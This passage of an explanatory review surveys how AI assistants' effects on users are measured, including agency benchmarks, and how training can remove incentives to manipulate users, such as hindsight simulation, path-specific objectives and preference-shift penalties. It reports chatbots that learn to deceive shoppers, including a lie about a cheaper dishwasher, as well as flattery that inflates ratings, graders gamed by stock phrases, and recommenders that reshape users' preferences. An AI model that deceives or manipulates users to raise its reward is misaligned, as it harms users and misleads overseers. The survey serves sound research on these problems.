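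Averaging the three needs could also hide a fall in autonomy. *Satisfied or Frustrated?*, a study of digital tools for people with chronic illnesses, notes that competence is the need that most consistently predicts whether people exercise. An assistant that pressured its users into walking might therefore raise competence enough to offset the lost autonomy in the average.

Need scores are most informative when a study includes a comparison without an agent. In one randomised trial, people reflected either by writing alone or by talking to an agent. The researchers suggested, as an explanation for their results, that writing alone may give people a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership over their thoughts. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of the trial's conversations, points out that the trial measured outcomes, not process, so it couldn't show whether the agent had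 reduced people's autonomy. In the transcripts, the agent seemed more adaptive than the auditors had expected.

Some researchers now have a language model estimate need satisfaction, without involving any human users. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four widely used models advise simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. Another model rated how well each conversation had calmed the caregiver, met their basic needs and followed good practice. All four advisers talked more than they listened and started solving problems before they had explored the situation. A reader can see those faults in a transcript, but it is much harder to tell whether a conversation satisfied someone's need for autonomy, especially when GPT-4.1 is simulating that person. In a separate check, the model judges agreed closely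 on the caregivers' broad personality traits (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on how prone they were to reactance (0.49).

### Grading the model's behaviour

Benchmarks measure only what the model did. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and test six model behaviours that they think support it. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages and scored their quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500, which they sent to 25 models.

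| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision, and promises to act on the answer | 39% |
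| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

OpenAI's o3 graded each reply, starting from 10 points and subtracting some for every fault on a list. Under "encourage learning", a reply loses 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for giving a method that requires no thought and 4 for asking no guiding questions, with a minimum score of zero.

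Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25%, compared with 56% for Meta's), because they tended to steer users away from their unusual values. Scores also changed sharply between generations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%, a change that ordinary capability tests would not have shown.

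An overall score is hard to interpret, though, because it combines behaviours that make conflicting demands. xAI's models did well on the four that mostly reward following instructions and worst on the two that most require pushing back. A benchmark with two behaviours of the first kind and four of the second would rank the same models differently. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not use the scores as targets.

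As a check on the grader, o3, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 agreed with the average human rating at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. This is reassuring about o3, but it raises doubts about the concept because people evidently disagree a good deal about which replies support someone's agency.

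Newer benchmarks are larger and use longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) combined 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and ran ten leading models through 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for it. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated judge.

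HumaneBench tests whether chatbots protect users' well-being, and its results depend heavily on a model's instructions. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, most of the 15 models became harmful when told to disregard well-being, and only four kept their safeguards. In *When AI helps too much*, Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) are developing a measure of whether a model gradually takes over the user's own reflection and coping. This can't be seen in a single reply, and probably not in six simulated turns either.

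All these scores measure what models do, usually with a simulated user. A clarifying question or a refusal to act as a user's boyfriend plausibly leaves a real person with more control over their life, but this needs testing, and Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials.

A grader can also reward stock phrases, for example by giving higher marks to any reply that includes "but you know best". A developer who trained against such a grader could end up with a model that adds this phrase before telling people exactly what to do. Sturgeon and colleagues showed that o3's grades barely changed when they reworded or reordered its instructions, but they would need to vary the replies to find out whether a stock phrase can raise its grades.

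Researchers could easily run that test by adding "you know best" to a random half of a set of replies and measuring how much the grades rise. They could then show the same replies to real people and check whether the phrase makes people more likely to consider an alternative or turn the advice down. If the phrase raises the grades but doesn't change what people do, the grader is scoring politeness.

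### People who want to be told

The test on important decisions penalizes a kind of reply that some real users would find exactly what they needed. The simulated users ask the model to decide for them and give reasons, such as being under stress. The model typically expresses hesitation and then makes a recommendation, which lowers its score.

Willing deference is compatible with autonomy as Peters and colleagues use the term, since a person can give up control gladly and for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deference is a problem only when it distorts people's beliefs, judgments or actions. Sturgeon and colleagues assume only that today's models shouldn't make consequential decisions after a single message. This is easier to defend, because four sentences about someone's marriage give a model very little information about it.

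For smaller matters, the assistant could ask people how much of the decision they want to hand over, and let them change their choice later. Someone who says "just tell me when to walk" has chosen to delegate that, and an assistant that responds with three reflective questions every morning is ignoring the choice. After a month, researchers could ask whether the person would choose the same again.

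### Is it paternalistic to measure benefit?

Using these measures may seem to put researchers' idea of a good life above people's own choices. If someone takes a walk when an assistant suggests it, it's not clear that a researcher is entitled to call the walk a mistake.

The objection also applies to compliance, because someone other than the user chose the walk, and counting walks as success assumes that walking is good for people. Measuring a benefit is also different from imposing it. A researcher can report that a third of households would rather not receive a letter without stopping anyone from receiving one.

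Sending energy reports only to people who ask for them would respect their wishes, but Allcott and Kessler calculate that it would hardly improve the gains, because inertia would keep so many people from signing up. They propose an algorithm that predicts which households would benefit most and sends the reports to those, which in the published version would double the gain. This means deciding on people's behalf, though they can still opt out. Burning less gas also reduces pollution for everyone else, which may be a good enough reason for the utility to send reports to people who don't want them, but this reason is separate from helping the recipient.

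The charge of paternalism applies most strongly to the benchmarks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count it as harmful when a model completes a student's task without any teaching. That standard is sensible for a 14-year-old's algebra homework but presumptuous for an adult finishing a compulsory course in a subject they will never use again. The benchmark does run matched scenarios with teenagers and adults, so researchers could apply a different standard to each group.

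Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover their own values, and warn that an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. A model that withholds an answer because its developer thinks effort is good for people comes close to substituting its judgment in this way. The best way to avoid this is for the model to explain the reason and give the answer if the user still wants it.

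### Three people and a daily walk

Suppose three people use the walking assistant for 12 weeks. Before it gives them any advice, each sets a goal of walking five days a week.

| | Owen | Marta | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Walks six days a week but hates the daily messages | Tells the assistant to stop after two weeks of daily walks, then walks five days a week with a neighbour | Walks every day on an injured knee, because the assistant said the pain was normal |
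| Compliance in the log | 86% | 17% | 100% |
| Own goal | Met | Met, if anyone asks her | Met |
| Later approval | Glad of the walks, but would pay $5 to stop the messages | Would refuse the messages even if free | Grateful, and would pay $10 to continue |
| Needs | Feels capable but pressured | Feels free, capable and connected | Feels free, capable and connected |
| Model's behaviour | Good marks, because every message ends with "but you know best" | Good marks for stopping when asked | Depends on whether the benchmark checks medical advice |

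Marta is the assistant's worst result by compliance but a good one by almost every other measure. Her refusal to take the messages even for free suggests that she didn't value them, but it doesn't show that trying them was a mistake. Learning that she is still walking also requires a phone call, and most companies don't call former users.

The measures give different results for Owen. He has met his goal, so a researcher who looked only at goals would leave the assistant as it is. But his answers about payment and pressure show that he wants the walks without the reminders. The designer could try sending him one message a week to see whether he keeps walking. The benchmark doesn't capture his preference because the grader reads the polite ending and has no contact with Owen.

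Ines does well on every measure that depends on her own report, because she doesn't know the advice was wrong. HumanAgencyBench would probably miss the error too, since it tests whether a model corrects a user's false claims, not whether the model makes false claims itself. To find the error, someone has to examine the knee. Telling her the result isn't paternalistic, and it would let her answer the payment question again with the information she lacked the first time.

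## Can a model be trained without a reason to influence its own score?

If the developer had trained the walking assistant on how much users would pay to keep it, Ines's grateful answer would have rewarded the bad advice about her knee. Any measure taken from a user has this weakness, because a model can raise the score by serving the user better or by changing the user's beliefs, mood or wishes, and training reinforces whichever works.

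Williams and colleagues tried filtering out harmful conversations, but this left the model with an incentive to influence its score, and it learned tactics the filter missed. Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive by changing when the user judges, whose preferences count or which effects earn reward, or by not using ratings at all.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to asking users to rate advice at the end of a conversation, before they know how it will turn out. They have to guess, and the model can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic during the conversation. The paper proposes showing evaluators the outcome before asking for a rating. Exposing people to real bad outcomes would be slow and unethical, so the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses simulated ones.

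In their main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer can't. Training works like this:

1. The customer names a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about the products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A simulator reports whether the purchase meets the requirement.
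4. The customer compares this visit with one to another shop, and training favours the chatbot's behaviour in the better visit.

Ordinary training skips the third step. As long as the simulator isn't given the conversation, a false claim about the resolution can't change the simulated outcome. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, served as the customer, the simulator and the judge, while the chatbots were smaller Llama models.

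Liang and colleagues measured customers' benefit separately from the chatbot's rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. After ordinary training, one chatbot had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its simulated customers had an average benefit of −0.71. After training with hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and the average benefit was 0.18.

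They then tried two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots, but customers of the one trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. The experimenters told participants what requirement to shop for, and no money was at stake, so real shoppers might have checked the claims more carefully.

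### How good does the simulator have to be?

When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator instead of Llama-3.1-70B, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that a simulator's mistakes don't give the chatbot a reason to deceive, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change those mistakes. But the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator always predicts that a certain diet will work, training will favour recommending that diet.

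The shopping simulator also had an easy job, since it only had to check whether a product had a feature. For advice about leaving a partner, it would have to predict years of someone's life. Liang and colleagues accept that such cases need more elaborate simulation, and their theory gives an idea of how far ahead it must look. If the simulation stops after step N, the consequences it leaves out could still be worth up to

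γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the consequences are worth at most 10 in total. Counting only through step 10 could miss up to 3.1 of that, while counting through step 50 would miss less than 0.05.

Training with hindsight also leaves a model able to deceive people about anything the outcome doesn't reveal. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks. The simulated outcome covered only that purchase, so it couldn't reveal the lie. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything, but outside an experiment people rarely find out about all the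 options they turned down.

The theory also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed, but a chatbot could convince a customer that 8K resolution doesn't matter, sell them a television without it, and still get a good rating.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Another possibility is to ask people how things turned out. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about a romantic interest. Replying "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but after weeks of such replies the person may have put off looking honestly at the situation. Ratings of single replies would never penalise this pattern.

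Follow-up surveys could, but they create what researchers call a credit-assignment problem. A single answer about regret arrives weeks later, and training has to work out which of hundreds of replies deserve the blame. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of reward, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.
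- Train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from part of it, and use the predictions as a reward along the way.
- Collect later outcomes from users, and favour whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

They haven't trained a model in any of these ways. They acknowledge that follow-ups could turn into surveillance and propose collecting as little data as possible from people who have agreed to it.

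Even when users report regret late, the model has been talking to them, perhaps every day, so it could reduce the regret they report by persuading them that they have nothing to regret.

### Which version of the user should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Standard reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed function. In the paper, the function depends on the user's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the model's actions can change. The same action can then have several scores, depending on which state of mind is used to evaluate it.

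Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. He would score the first day of this at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later day at +100. The system would lose 100 points over one day but gain 100 over three, so training it to look further ahead creates an incentive to convert him. By contrast, looking further ahead removes the incentive to show clickbait, which earns clicks today but loses trust later. They conclude that no choice of time horizon prevents every kind of unwanted influence.

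So the developer has to choose whose judgment counts. In an invented example, Nora asks an assistant in January how to spend her evenings until June. She currently likes running. Left alone, she would gradually have come to prefer singing in a choir. If the assistant praises television all spring, she will come to prefer that. The numbers are scores out of 10:

| What the assistant encourages | By Nora's January preferences | By the June preferences she would have had without it | By her actual June preferences |
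|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Choir | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Television | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Training a model on her January preferences leads it to encourage running, and training it on the preferences she would have developed alone leads it to encourage the choir. Training it on what she says in June leads it to encourage television, because that encouragement changes her before she gives the score. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to this last option, since people rate an answer after it may have influenced them.

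Relying on earlier preferences also causes problems. The assistant would keep pushing Nora to run after she had legitimately lost interest. It can even make someone miserable, as in a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

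The counterfactual preferences in the middle column seem the most reasonable for Nora, but nobody can observe them. They also aren't always good, since a person left alone might have taken up gambling.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight such rules. The most cautious requires that the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would judge the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. Each rule either permits some influence that people might object to or can forbid almost everything. The analysis assumes that the developer knows exactly what users want and how that will change, so the problem is harder for real systems. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled which version of a person to serve.

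### Penalising changes in preferences

The earlier paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) combines several of these judges instead of choosing one. The researchers first train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model infers users' preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them, so a developer can check for problems before releasing it.

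They then define some preference changes as "safe" relative to baselines. One baseline is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The training reward adds up the value of what users pick as judged by their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. A recommender that changes people's tastes to make them easier to please does well on current preferences and badly on the other two.

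All the users were simulated, and the researchers made some tastes more predictable than others so that changing people would pay:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

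Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender had the highest engagement, but its choices were worthless by users' original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which would matter to a company.

Those figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked well and reduced engagement by only about 14%. The learned model was less reliable as a safety check. It estimated that the unpenalised recommender would score 1.48 by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations, but the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised system higher overall, but a developer who saw only the estimate for the unpenalised system might have thought that system fairly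 harmless.

It isn't obvious how to apply this to chatbots. People can still use random recommendations, but random replies would be gibberish, so the baseline would have to be the user's life without the chatbot. That is hard to estimate for someone who talks to one every day.

### Blocking the route through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reward for changing people without deciding which changes are bad. A simple chain shows the idea:

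message → user's state → rating.

A message can also affect the rating directly, for instance by answering the question. Ordinary training rewards the total effect. A path-specific objective rewards only the direct effect, by asking how the user would have rated this message if their state were what a default message would have produced:

- ordinary training maximises rating(message, state after this message);
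- path-specific training maximises rating(message, state after the default message).

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the default is a plain, accurate answer:

| Message | Actual rating | Rating with the user's confidence held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 7 |
| Flattering answer | 9 | 5 |

The flattering answer gets a 9 because it inflates the user's confidence. A user whose confidence hadn't changed would notice that the answer contains little about the plan and give it a 5, so path-specific training favours the plain answer.

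Farquhar and colleagues call a state "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. One of their examples is political beliefs. They demonstrate the method with a toy agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent, whose reward is calculated as though the person were still on the path, takes the long way round for 1 point. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

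Under this method, the agent has no reason to change the delicate state, but it may still change it as a side effect. In a second experiment, with a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anybody will still radicalise someone if the material that interests them most has that effect.

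Measuring the blocked effect is also difficult, because nobody can observe how a flattered user would have rated the same message if they hadn't been flattered. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. Developers also need a way to observe the user's state and a causal diagram of how it affects everything else.

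*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies a related causal idea to language models for a different purpose. It tries to stop a model's reward from depending on irrelevant features of an answer, such as its length. That could prevent long-winded replies, but length is a property of the text, so developers can measure it far more easily than a user's confidence.

### Leaving ratings out

A model can't get a better rating by changing the user if its training uses no ratings. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant this way in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They aimed to increase the user's empowerment, which is roughly how much the user's next action affects what happens later. A user typing a predictable line has little empowerment at that moment, so the assistant should write the line and stop when the user has a real decision to make.

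The training method, called Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model estimates how likely each possible stretch of the code after the cut is. The method selects the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write only that stretch. With simulated programmers, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a simpler form of training on the same code. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) had earlier tested an empowerment objective in a cooking game and grid-based puzzles.

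In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. The results also show how slippery acceptance is as a measure:

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Ellis and colleagues present Empower's higher acceptance rate as a success. But multiplying each assistant's acceptance rate by its number of suggestions gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person for Empower and 21 for the other assistant. A company that counted accepted suggestions would therefore have picked the assistant people liked less. Ellis and colleagues recognise this problem. For the simulated programmers, they also used a score that counts only correct programs and subtracts for the text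 a person had to read and write.

Empower avoids the incentive to influence users by giving up much of what makes an adviser useful. Predictable text helps in a program full of routine code, but when someone is about to send an angry resignation letter, the most predictable continuation is probably more of the letter rather than advice to reconsider it.

### What happens to a good teacher?

A good maths tutor changes what pupils understand and sometimes what they enjoy, and the remedies treat that welcome influence very differently:

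| Remedy | What the developer has to know | What happens to the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | What each piece of advice leads to | Earns reward if the simulator predicts the later benefit |
| Judging by counterfactual preferences | How pupils would have changed without the tutor | Earns nothing for a love of maths they wouldn't have developed alone |
| Preference-shift penalty | The same, and how preferences show up in choices | Loses reward by serving that new interest at the expense of old ones |
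| Path-specific objective | Which states are delicate, and how they affect the score | Earns nothing for improving pupils' understanding, if that counts as delicate |
| Empower | What people are likely to write next | Fills in the routine steps and explains nothing new |

Developers can make the path-specific objective less strict by blocking only some states. In the recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system earn their loyalty through good recommendations. A tutor's developer could likewise protect pupils' political views and leave their understanding open to influence. This separation works for algebra, but a lesson on the economics of taxation may change both.

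Of these remedies, only hindsight simulation and Empower have been used to train language models that real people then used. Participants made a single pretend purchase in the hindsight simulation study and programmed for 15 minutes in the Empower study. In both studies, the training data came from other language models and did not include participants' reactions, so neither study tested a model that keeps learning from the same people it is influencing.

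Asking users for consent beforehand may be the most practical way to allow influence they welcome. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether an assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The assistant would give its reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it or change its role. Defaults and labels can still steer that choice, as Anderson and colleagues admit, but at least users make it before the coaching begins.

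It doesn't settle what the coach should do when the user's wishes change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Weeks later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant has spent those weeks soothing her worries about her health, her new request is weak evidence that she is better off with the burger. If it has kept encouraging her to eat well and she has changed her mind anyway, the case for ordering it is much stronger.
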